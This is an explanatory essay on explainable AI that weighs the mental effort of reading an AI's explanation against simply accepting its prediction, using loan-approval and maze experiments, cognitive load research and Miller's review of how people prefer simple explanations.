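# When an AI explanation takes more mental effort than accepting the prediction

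## What an AI explanation asks of its reader

An AI explanation is whatever a system shows alongside a prediction to tell a person why the system produced it. A prediction here is any output a person might act on, such as a label, a recommendation, or an answer to a question. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of how people explain things to each other, describes the field's working hypothesis that users who get reasons will understand a system better and therefore trust it.

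The hypothesis leaves out the time and concentration needed to follow an explanation, which are sometimes more than the reader can spare, while accepting a prediction takes only a moment. An explanation's interpretation cost is the time and mental effort a person needs to follow it well enough to judge the prediction by it.

Suppose an applicant asks for a $20,000 loan to buy a delivery van. The file has eleven entries, including a monthly income of $3,800, fourteen months of self-employment, two missed card payments last year and very little other debt. An AI system puts the chance of default at 55% and recommends rejecting the application. A loan officer has to decide whether to accept that recommendation.

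### Forms of explanation

The simplest form is highlighting. The system marks the lines of the file that counted most towards the prediction, here the missed payments and the date the business opened. The officer can find these lines with almost no effort, but must then work out why fourteen months matters and whether some unmarked line outweighs it. How much a highlight leaves out depends on the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and the highlight showed the entire route to the predicted exit. A reader could check the prediction by following the route to see whether it went through a wall, whereas no marked line in a loan file is enough to settle whether the prediction is right.

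Feature weights put a number on each entry. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction over many applicants, and divides it among the entries. If the average chance of default is 20%, the chart might show 25 points added for the missed payments, 15 added for the short self-employment, 5 taken off for the low debt and nothing for the rest, which makes 55%. The officer must weigh the bars against each other and then decide whether two missed payments deserve 25 points. The second task is harder, and the chart doesn't contain the answer. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of help. Ten of those who saw SHAP charts said they needed to know more about where the weights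 came from.

A rule has the form "if at least two missed payments and under two years of self-employment, then reject". Checking that the applicant fits it takes seconds, but understanding how much to conclude from it takes longer. Cau and Spano used a method called Anchors, which reports each rule's precision, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the system gives the same output. They set the precision threshold at 95%, which means that the system rejects nearly all applicants who fit this rule, rightly or wrongly. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that 95% of such applicants default.

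The same experiment tested two kinds of explanation based on example applications. The first showed the application beside the three most similar ones in the training data, with the system's prediction for each. The second showed three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would get the opposite prediction, such as the same applicant with thirty months of self-employment. Both require the reader to compare the application with three others, up to 33 values in all, and work out from the differences what affects the prediction. To keep this manageable, Cau and Spano highlighted the values that differed.

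A written rationale puts the reasons into sentences, such as "The applicant's income is recent and irregular, and the missed payments suggest trouble managing it." Reading one takes more effort than it appears to, because the officer has to separate the statements the file can confirm from the inferences it can't, and check, for example, whether the income was irregular or only recent. Wording can also add effort without adding content. In the maze experiments, the written version of a route was "left, up, right, up", and the reader had to trace each word on the grid to recover what the highlight showed at a glance. A rationale may also describe how the system arrived at its prediction, or merely give reasons for the prediction. Miller calls the first explanation and the second justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing the process behind it.

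Language models have introduced another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. For the van loan, the trace might run to several pages and include a monthly repayment, an assumption about seasonal income, a reconsideration of that assumption and a revised figure. To check it, the officer has to know at each point which figures still stand. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, attributes much of the difficulty to continuous text, which makes the reader keep track of extracted facts, inferences and interim results all at once. The length of traces is a separate practical problem.

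### What explanations are for

The loan officer wants an explanation mainly to catch the system's mistakes. If the missed payments turn out to be a bank's clerical error, the officer should put little trust in a prediction based on them. A trainee may read explanations to learn what separates good loans from bad ones, and Miller, drawing on work in psychology, treats learning as the primary function of explanation. A rejected applicant needs to know what to dispute or change, so "thirty months of self-employment would have been enough" is more useful than a chart of weights. The bank's auditors want accountability, which requires a record they can later use to work out who decided what and why.

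These purposes call for very different amounts of reading. To catch a mistake, the officer must follow the explanation before deciding the case. An auditor can pick one file in a hundred and spend a week on it. Miller also lists persuasion as a function of explanation, and points out that the explainer and the listener may have different goals. A software vendor, for example, wants officers to trust its product, but an explanation that quickly wins their trust may do nothing to help an officer check whether the prediction is right.

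### Accepting and rejecting predictions

The officer can accept or reject the prediction, and the prediction can be right or wrong. That gives four outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | The applicant would default (prediction right) | The applicant would repay (prediction wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer accepts the prediction** | Appropriate reliance: the bank avoids a bad loan | Overreliance: the bank turns away a good customer |
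| **Officer rejects the prediction** | Underreliance: the bank makes a bad loan | Appropriate reliance: the bank makes a good loan |

Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of wrong predictions that a person accepts, so someone who accepts four of five wrong predictions has an overreliance of 80%. Underreliance is the share of right predictions that a person rejects. The share of cases a person decides correctly can hide both. In Cau and Spano's experiment, the system was right about five of the eight applications in the main session, so a participant who accepted every prediction would have decided 62.5% of the cases correctly, with an overreliance of 100%.

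Counting how often people follow the system is even less informative. The main analysis of reliance in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) shows that participants in an experiment followed the AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Following the AI more often helps when its predictions are right but hurts when they are wrong.

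Overreliance is harder to measure in yes-or-no decisions, because someone who ignores the system and flips a coin will still agree with about half of its wrong predictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly to reduce this chance agreement to a quarter. The measurement problem is worse in real lending, where an applicant the bank turns down never gets the chance to repay that loan, so the bank seldom learns which of its refusals were due to overreliance.

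### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. The idea comes from educational psychology, where John Sweller and others developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s as a guide to designing lessons. Working memory holds the information a person is using, and it has room for only a few new items. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two estimates of this limit, about seven items and about four. The limit doesn't apply to familiar material. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of the word "characteristics". A fluent reader takes it in as a single item, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from many interacting parts.

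The theory separates two sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of things a person must consider together. Judging whether the applicant can afford the van means relating income, repayments, other debts and the likely takings of a young business, and no screen design removes that work. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation. If the weights sit in one window and the application in another, with different names for the same entries, the officer spends effort matching them that could have gone into judging the loan. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to software, calls this split attention and counts redundant information as another common source of extraneous load.

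The two loads add together, so a clumsy display does the most harm when the case is already hard. Older accounts include a third kind, germane load, for the effort of learning. Sweller and colleagues now treat it as the working memory devoted to intrinsic load, not as an additional load.

An explanation has no fixed load, because load also depends on what the reader knows. An experienced officer combines six facts into one picture of a young business with a thin financial cushion, while a trainee sees six separate facts. Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore knowledge "largely useless", which is a reason not to grade explanations by counting their words or features. Their own theory also has a weakness, because many of the experiments behind it never measured load directly. Researchers used the theory to design a lesson, and when students learned more, they took the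 result as support.

### Measuring effort

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they estimate it from other measures. Across 87 studies of software usability, Darejeh and colleagues found that performance measures were the most common (19%), followed by the NASA-TLX questionnaire (12%) and eye fixations (11%).

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, since the computer records it anyway, but it is ambiguous. The officer might spend four minutes on the van loan because of careful checking, confusion or a phone call, and might finish in ten seconds after grasping the explanation at once or without looking at it.

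The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) began as a way to assess pilots' workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The original version weighted the six ratings by having people choose which mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. Researchers now commonly skip this step, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), because it takes time and brings no clear benefit. In the unweighted average, physical demand counts for a sixth of the score, even when the task is reading a bar chart at a desk.

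*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) collects more serious objections. One rating for a whole task blends the worst moment with the average, so an explanation with a single baffling step can score the same as one that is mildly tiring throughout. Equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in load. Doing badly at a task can make it seem more demanding afterwards. People in two samples did nothing but wait, yet averaged 12.0 and 14.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. In their own experiment, Babaei and colleagues compared NASA-TLX with a rival questionnaire and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may reflect how people see themselves and be only loosely connected to their mental processing.

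A shorter questionnaire has the same problem. Cau and Spano asked participants only to rate the difficulty of each application from 1 to 7. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights, yet they gave lower difficulty ratings with counterfactuals when the system's prediction was right. Any questionnaire can also miss skipped explanations, because an officer who ignored the explanation can honestly report that the task was easy.

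A second task done at the same time gives a less subjective measure of mental effort. The officer might have to respond to a tone while studying the explanation, and slower responses would suggest that the explanation was taking up more capacity. But the tasks may draw on different capacities, as listening and looking partly do, in which case a demanding chart would not slow the responses. The second task also changes the situation being measured. In a virtual-reality training study, *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), adding arithmetic to the main task raised the workload and frustration that participants reported. An officer under that extra strain may give up on an explanation that would have been manageable without it.

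The last measure is how much pay people will give up to get an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people a choice between solving a maze with only the AI's prediction, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for 50. After each choice, the pay for the version with the explanation rose if the person had turned it down and fell if they had chosen it. Where that pay settled after five choices showed how much the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one. That difference is worth roughly two cents, so it is a weak basis for estimating what a bank would have to pay its staff.

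The formula in the paper also doesn't quite match its description. Two easy choices in a row take the pay from 50 credits to 25 and then back up to 37.5. If the experiment used that formula, it understated the value of the explanations people liked best.

A price is more direct evidence than a questionnaire because it reflects what people choose rather than what they report. But participants earned their credits for correct answers, so an explanation that made them more likely to be right was worth paying for even if it saved no effort. The price therefore reflects both effort and accuracy, and the experiment can't show how much of it was due to effort.

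## When reading an explanation is worth the effort

Following any explanation, good or bad, takes more time and effort than accepting the prediction, even when the explanation is a highlighted route through a maze. Accepting the prediction takes some effort too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats extracting what matters for a decision from a probability as mental work, and a loan officer who sees "55%" has to decide whether that is too risky for this loan. But that effort is small, and the officer has to make it with or without an explanation.

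A better test includes two other amounts. The unaided checking effort is the time and mental effort needed to check the prediction, or solve the task, without the explanation. The checking benefit is what a person can expect to gain by catching incorrect predictions, minus what they can expect to lose by rejecting correct ones.

### Three ways to respond to a prediction

The loan officer can check the recommendation with the explanation, check it without the explanation, or accept it unchecked. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same three options. If both kinds of check catch the same mistakes, the officer should use whichever takes less effort, as long as the benefit of checking outweighs that effort. Otherwise, the officer should accept the recommendation unchecked.

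The best choice depends on the file as much as on the explanation. An experienced officer might read the eleven entries for the van loan in two minutes, while a reasoning trace of several pages takes ten. The officer should then skip the trace and read the file, even if a check is worth half an hour. If the file held 300 pages of bank statements, reading the trace might take less effort. If a check is worth only thirty seconds, the officer should read neither the file nor the trace.

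An explanation therefore prevents overreliance only when checking the prediction is worth the effort of interpreting the explanation but not the effort of checking without it. If checking is worth the effort even without the explanation, a sensible reader would have checked anyway, and the explanation at best saves time. If checking is worth neither effort, nobody has reason to do it. So an experiment can find no change in overreliance even though the explanation it tested was clear and accurate.

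### What checking is worth

Four quantities determine the checking benefit. Let p be the system's accuracy and V the value of a right answer compared with a wrong one. Let d be the share of wrong predictions that the reader catches and corrects, and f the share of right predictions that the reader wrongly rejects. Then, for each prediction:

checking benefit = (1 − p)dV − pfV

The left-hand term is the gain from correcting mistakes, and the right-hand term is the loss from changing right answers to wrong ones. Noticing a mistake isn't enough to produce a gain, because someone who rejects a wrong maze exit may then pick another wrong one.

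The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues provide figures for a worked example. The system was right 80% of the time, and participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or $12 an hour. In one experiment, a right answer also earned a bonus of either $0.50 or $0.01. Suppose a reader who checks the predictions corrects 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the right ones. Out of 100 predictions, the reader would fix 18 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 1.6 of the 80 right ones, so checking would add 16.4 right answers.

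At $0.50 each, that is worth 8.2 cents per prediction. Time at $12 an hour costs a third of a cent per second, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than about 25 seconds. At $0.01 each, the limit is about half a second, which is too short to read anything.

| System's accuracy | Wrong predictions fixed, per 100 | Right predictions spoiled, per 100 | Longest check that pays at $0.50 | Longest check that pays at $0.01 |
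|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 1.6 | 25 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 11 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 98% | 1.8 | 1.96 | none | none |

At 98% accuracy, the reader turns slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so checking loses about a twelfth of a cent even if it takes no effort. With these values of d and f, the benefit becomes negative when accuracy exceeds 97.8%, whatever a right answer is worth.

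Both d and f are assumptions here, and 0.9 is a generous value for d. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a similar formula, which they call the verification surplus, and illustrate it with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The AI alone diagnosed 14 patients correctly, and the clinician working with the AI diagnosed 15 correctly. From this they estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The share both detected and corrected was lower, at one in 24. The whole estimate depends on a single patient, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Because the formula has no counterpart to f, we also can't tell whether the clinician caught several errors but changed several right answers to wrong ones.

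The value of d also changes with p. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people searched images for a letter T among near-identical shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around what it had supposedly found. When the AI was very accurate, participants became less likely to notice its errors. If the same happens elsewhere, the benefit of checking shrinks faster as accuracy rises than the table shows.

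Choosing V also takes care, because one kind of mistake can cost more than the other. Suppose the bank loses $2,000 in interest when it turns away a good customer and $12,000 when it makes a bad loan. Overturning a correct rejection then loses the bank six times as much as overturning a mistaken one gains it. With d and f as before, checking the system's rejections is no longer worthwhile once 88% of them are right.

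The formula also covers a reader who ignores the prediction and solves the task alone. If that person is right with probability h, and their mistakes are independent of the system's, then d is h, f is 1 − h, and the benefit simplifies to (h − p)V. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule differently in *When Thinking Pays Off* and conclude that a rational person will sometimes defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. In pilot tests of the mazes, for example, people were right 83.5% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. At $0.50 a maze, that advantage is worth 1.75 cents, or about five seconds of work. The two kinds of check can therefore have different benefits, so a full comparison subtracts each one's cost from its benefit.

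### The argument for skipping an explanation

The case for leaving an explanation unread can now be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Following the explanation takes effort.
2. Accepting the prediction takes almost none.
3. What the reader can expect to gain by checking with the explanation is worth less than the effort of following it.
4. So the reader has good reason to skip the explanation.

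The first two premises hold nearly everywhere, so the argument usually depends on the third. That premise is false for a $0.50 maze with a route the reader can follow in ten seconds, but true for the same maze at $0.01. The conclusion is also narrower than it may look, because someone can skip the explanation and still check the prediction, as an officer does by reading the loan file instead of the trace.

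A reader who skips an explanation for good reasons can still accept a wrong prediction, which counts as overreliance if judged by the outcome. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this way of judging in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two identical loan applications with the same AI recommendation, where one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Accepting the recommendation was right in one case and overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. This standard is fairer to the reader, but it leaves out effort, so the maze solver who saves a minute by deferring to an AI slightly less accurate than they are still fails it.

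The argument so far needs another premise to show that an explanation is counterproductive, meaning that it leaves its reader worse off than the prediction alone. A reader who can freely skip the explanation gets the same prediction and loses no time. The explanation is useless to that reader, and whoever built it has wasted their work, but the reader's decision is no worse.

An explanation could leave readers worse off if they can't skip it. If a rule forces someone to spend 25 seconds on every $0.01 maze, each check uses eight cents of time to gain a sixth of a cent. Readers might also skim the explanation. If 80% of the predictions are right, someone who skims might correct only 30% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones, which would fix six answers in every hundred and spoil eight. The mere presence of an explanation might also persuade readers to accept predictions they would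 otherwise have checked. Each of these is a claim about how readers behave and needs its own evidence.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

The third premise fails when an explanation makes checking both quick and reliable. According to Fok and Weld, explanations improve individual decisions almost only to the extent that they let a person check whether the answer is correct. Describing how the system reached the answer often doesn't help with this. Fok and Weld compare the helpful cases to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is fast. For example, colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match may require a huge search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

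To support the claim, they tabulate 29 results from published experiments and check each for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed verification show complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 do, and in those three, people also achieved it with only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the outcomes were published. The five successes also involve unusual tasks, such as mazes and trivia questions, so the table can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task.

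Their examples do show that ease of reading isn't enough. A reader can take seconds to confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighted praise in a film review is just as quick to read, but it doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. In the formula, the interpretation cost is low for both highlights, but d is high only for the encyclopedia.

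A slight change in the question can have the same effect. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a way out. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, the route to one of them proves very little, and the reader needs the shortest route to each. Similarly, when the AI boxed the wrong letter in Matzen and colleagues' study, participants could find the mistake just by looking inside the box, but when it missed a target, they had to search the whole image and did much worse.

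Loan decisions are near the unhelpful end of this range, because the officer can't check in the file whether the applicant will repay. An explanation may still expose a flaw, such as a clerical error behind the prediction, but Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often enough to matter. Many wrong predictions have plausible reasons, and a prediction made for bad reasons is sometimes right. An applicant predicted to default because of a clerical error might default anyway, and an officer who discards the prediction still has to judge the loan from scratch.

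Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation should be judged by how much it improves a particular decision, not by verifiability. This requires first defining the decision: the possible actions, the unknown fact that makes one action better than another, and a score for each combination of action and fact. Researchers can then estimate three values. The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would score by using the details of each case than by treating every case alike. The human-complementary value is the part of that improvement people don't already achieve unaided. The behavioral value is the change in people's actual scores when they receive the explanation.

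Under this approach, a perfectly rational reader who already has the prediction and everything the system based it on gains nothing from the explanation. The system computed the explanation from those same inputs, so it adds no information about the case. Explanations help real people only because they can't extract everything from a file by themselves. An explanation gives the loan officer an easier or better way to use the facts already in the file.

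Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, by prompting people to use what they know. For example, the officer who remembers a phone call about the clerical error only needs to see "missed payments" highlighted. Their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews gives this conclusion some support. Highlighting words raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even though Fok and Weld say highlights don't allow verification in that task. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with the explanation's content. The two papers also use different standards. Fok and Weld require the person and the AI together to do better than either alone, while Guo and colleagues count any improvement over having no explanation.

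Their measure of behavioral value includes the quality of the decision but not the effort behind it, so ten points of accuracy count the same whether they took ten seconds or ten minutes. Subtracting the interpretation cost would fix this and make the measure consistent with the three-way comparison.

### Objections

People don't calculate (1 − p)dV − pfV before reading an explanation, and few know how accurate the system is or how good they are at catching its mistakes. The argument for skipping still holds, because it concerns what readers have reason to do, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what they will do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the formula implies they should, but gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they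 overrated their own judgement. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in research on diagnostic automation: people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. The formula is therefore a better guide to whether people will put in more or less effort than to exactly when they will stop reading. Mistaken beliefs can also mislead a careful reader, who will skip a check worth eight cents if they take an 80% accurate system for a 98% accurate one.

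A more serious difficulty is that the person who reads the explanation often doesn't suffer from the error. Suppose a right decision is worth $1,000 to the bank and the officer's time costs $40 an hour. With the same p, d and f as in the maze example, the bank should want the officer to spend up to four hours on a check. By the same calculation, an officer whose own stake, in blame or bonus, is $1 has reason to spend about 15 seconds. The rejected applicant, who loses a van and perhaps a business, has no say in how long the officer spends.

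Huang and colleagues build their model around this conflict. In the model, workers who use AI in the way that suits them best can leave their employer worse off, even if they are neither biased nor lazy. Becoming somewhat better at spotting errors can make things worse, because a worker may then hand over tasks to the AI before being good enough to supervise it. Their clinician fits this description, though one person's record is limited evidence. With the AI, the clinician finished each case about a third faster but was right about 15 patients instead of 17.

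Giving the reader a larger stake in a right answer can make checking worthwhile, but the stake needed grows as the system improves. In the maze example, ten seconds of checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth about 20 cents to the reader when the system is 80% accurate, 46 cents at 90% and $1.28 at 95%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Because it is so expensive to motivate people to check a better system, an organisation may reasonably prefer a less reliable AI or give up on human checking altogether.

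Holstein and colleagues tested a more selective payment with 180 participants who classified distorted photographs. Some could earn a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves. Offering the bonus only where the AI was unsure of its answer directed people's effort to the images where they had something to add, which reduced overreliance and improved results. When the bonus was available on every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

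The formula also leaves out benefits beyond the case at hand. Suppose a reader spends five minutes on one explanation, at a cost of $1 at the maze rate, and learns enough to raise d by ten percentage points over the next 200 predictions. At $0.50 per right answer and 80% accuracy, that improvement is worth $2, although no single prediction would have justified the reading. Checking also teaches people how far to trust the system. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who repeatedly choose among the same three options, and only those who verify an answer learn for certain whether the AI was right. The users don't count this knowledge as a reason to verify, so they check less than their long-term interest would justify. Effects on skill may matter too. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a theoretical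 model that more AI assistance can lower people's productivity when their skills depend on how they work.

A rejected applicant has one explanation to read and a $20,000 loan at stake, so even an hour of reading may be worthwhile. Unlike the officer, the applicant is deciding what to dispute or change. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models this kind of problem as a game in which the listener picks one factor to alter and scores if altering it would change the outcome. An explanation with no value to the officer under the formula could score well in that game.

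Cases are most awkward when an explanation changes the reader's goal. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure. The officer grants the loan for that reason. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the stated goal may be the wrong one. If the applicant later defaults, the formula counts the officer's decision as a mistaken rejection of a correct prediction.

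## What Miller's review says about complex explanations

One way to make an explanation easier to interpret is to give fewer reasons. Miller's review, which appeared online in 2017 and in a journal in 2019, supports this with the finding that people leave out most of the reasons when they explain things to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and discussed a selection of them, but did not run an experiment on people who use AI. Most of the research in the review concerns how people explain accidents, illnesses and one another's behaviour, so applying it to a loan officer reading a chart of feature weights requires a further argument.

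### How people choose which causes to mention

People rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. Miller illustrates this with a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in an experiment. In it, a Mr Jones dies in a collision with a truck. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of it contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Someone explaining the death would mention only one or two causes, such as the drugs the truck driver had taken. Hilton argues that people select causes because the full chain is often too large to comprehend.

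People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so they select causes that differ between the two cases. They also favour unusual causes. They explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was also necessary but is present at every launch. People also consider what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They talked about George's background or the circumstances of the fight, depending on which they believed the listener didn't already know.

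An explanation in conversation is short because the speaker has worked out what the listener needs. An AI system that shows only the three largest feature weights also gives a short explanation, but it shows those three regardless of what the user needs. If the loan officer already noticed the missed payments when opening the file, a short chart with missed payments at the top adds little.

Miller takes the general principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the rules that people follow in cooperative conversation. Grice's maxims concern quality (say only what you have reason to believe), quantity (say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear and orderly). An AI explanation can therefore break the maxim of quantity by giving too little information, such as a highlighted line with no reason attached, or too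 much, such as a ten-page reasoning trace.

Miller concludes that unnecessary information in an explanation "would increase the cognitive load of the explainee" (the person receiving the explanation) and "dilutes the effects of the information that is truly important". Miller cites experiments for the dilution but none for the cognitive load, which he treats as obvious. It probably is obvious for information that nobody needs, but in practice it is hard to tell which information that is, because a line that looks unnecessary may be the one that exposes a mistake.

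The claim that simple explanations are better could mean that people prefer them, understand a system better with them, or make better decisions with them. Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a loan officer might like a one-line rationale but learn nothing from it about how the system works, and reject a good customer because of it.

### The preference for fewer causes

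Miller's main evidence on preference begins with an experiment Read and Marcus-Newhall published in 1993. Participants read about Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant, which would account for all three symptoms. Another was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a stomach virus. Participants rated the pregnancy explanation higher.

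The participants may have thought the single cause more likely. If pregnancy and the three other conditions each have a 10% chance of being true, the other three have a one in a thousand chance of all being true, assuming they are independent. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that Read and Marcus-Newhall's data allow this reading, because by the participants' estimates the combination was less probable than the single cause in every story.

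Lombrozo used invented diseases to study simplicity separately from probability. Participants played a doctor treating an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases. If those two are independent, about 504 aliens have both, ten times as many as have the single disease. Seven of the 18 students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease. As a group, the students responded to the frequencies but chose as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely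 as the alternative.

Most participants could have done the calculation. In a separate maths problem, 69% correctly worked out the probability of two things being true together, but they were hardly less likely than the rest to choose the single disease. They seem not to have thought of doing the same calculation for the alien. In a milder version of the task, where 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told a new group outright that about 73 aliens had both, only 17% chose it. When participants were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%.

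These results suggest that people use simplicity in place of a probability they haven't worked out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe one possible reason. Diseases are usually rare, so having one is generally more likely than having two. That assumption is sensible in almost every setting, but not for the diseases on Zorg.

The results also complicate another of Miller's main findings, that "probabilities probably don't matter" in explanations. Miller means that people find statistics unsatisfying as reasons, which is plausible. A student who asks why an exam went badly doesn't want to hear that most students scored 50%. But a number can be useful even to a reader who finds it unsatisfying. In Lombrozo's task, a single extra number stopped most people from choosing the less likely diagnosis.

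People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes, either. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes a study by Zemla and colleagues, who took explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to questions such as why college tuition has risen. Participants rated the more complex explanations higher, and both the number of mechanisms and the amount of detail contributed. Zemla and colleagues suggest that the kind of cause may matter. If one cause guarantees the effect, further causes add nothing, but if each cause only makes the effect more likely, each added cause strengthens the explanation.

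*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports similar results from an experiment with 544 adults. People preferred one cause over two most strongly when they had to explain two independent effects, such as the alien's two symptoms. The preference was modest when the two causes were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and under a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. Loan defaults are more like the tuition example than the purple spots, because several factors each raise the chance of a default and none guarantees it. Lombrozo's alien experiment is therefore a poor guide to which explanations a loan officer would prefer.

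The experiments also don't measure the effort of following an explanation. Lombrozo counts the causes in an explanation, and a diagnosis with two diseases takes barely a second longer to read than a diagnosis with one. Experiments that vary the size of a model or rule come closer to measuring that effort.

### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

Miller bases his claim about dilution largely on *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989). The dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated in 1981, is the tendency of irrelevant facts to make people's predictions less extreme. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade point average of a student named Robert and told them that the average at their university was about 3.0. Some learned only how many hours Robert studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or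 racquetball three or four times a month, described himself as cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades.

When participants knew only the study hours, their predictions differed from 3.0 by an average of 0.575 grade points. When irrelevant facts were added, the difference fell to 0.315. Adding relevant facts, such as Robert finding most of his courses boring, made predictions slightly more extreme, so the amount of information did not cause the drop.

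Some participants expected an interview afterwards about how they had formed their impressions, and they thought about the evidence more thoroughly. The irrelevant facts still cut the difference from 0.62 to 0.11 for them, so laziness was not the cause either. In their written notes, they tried hard to find a use for everything. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another took his sport as a sign of energy. A bank that requires officers to justify their decisions could, in the same way, make them more susceptible to irrelevant details in an explanation.

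It is harder to say whether participants made worse predictions. Robert was fictional, so he had no real grades to compare the predictions with. Study hours are an imperfect guide to grades, so a prediction closer to the average may have been better. Tetlock and Boettger generally treat dilution as a bias, but they also offer a more charitable reading based on Grice. People normally mention facts because they're relevant, so participants could reasonably assume the experimenter had a reason for mentioning tennis.

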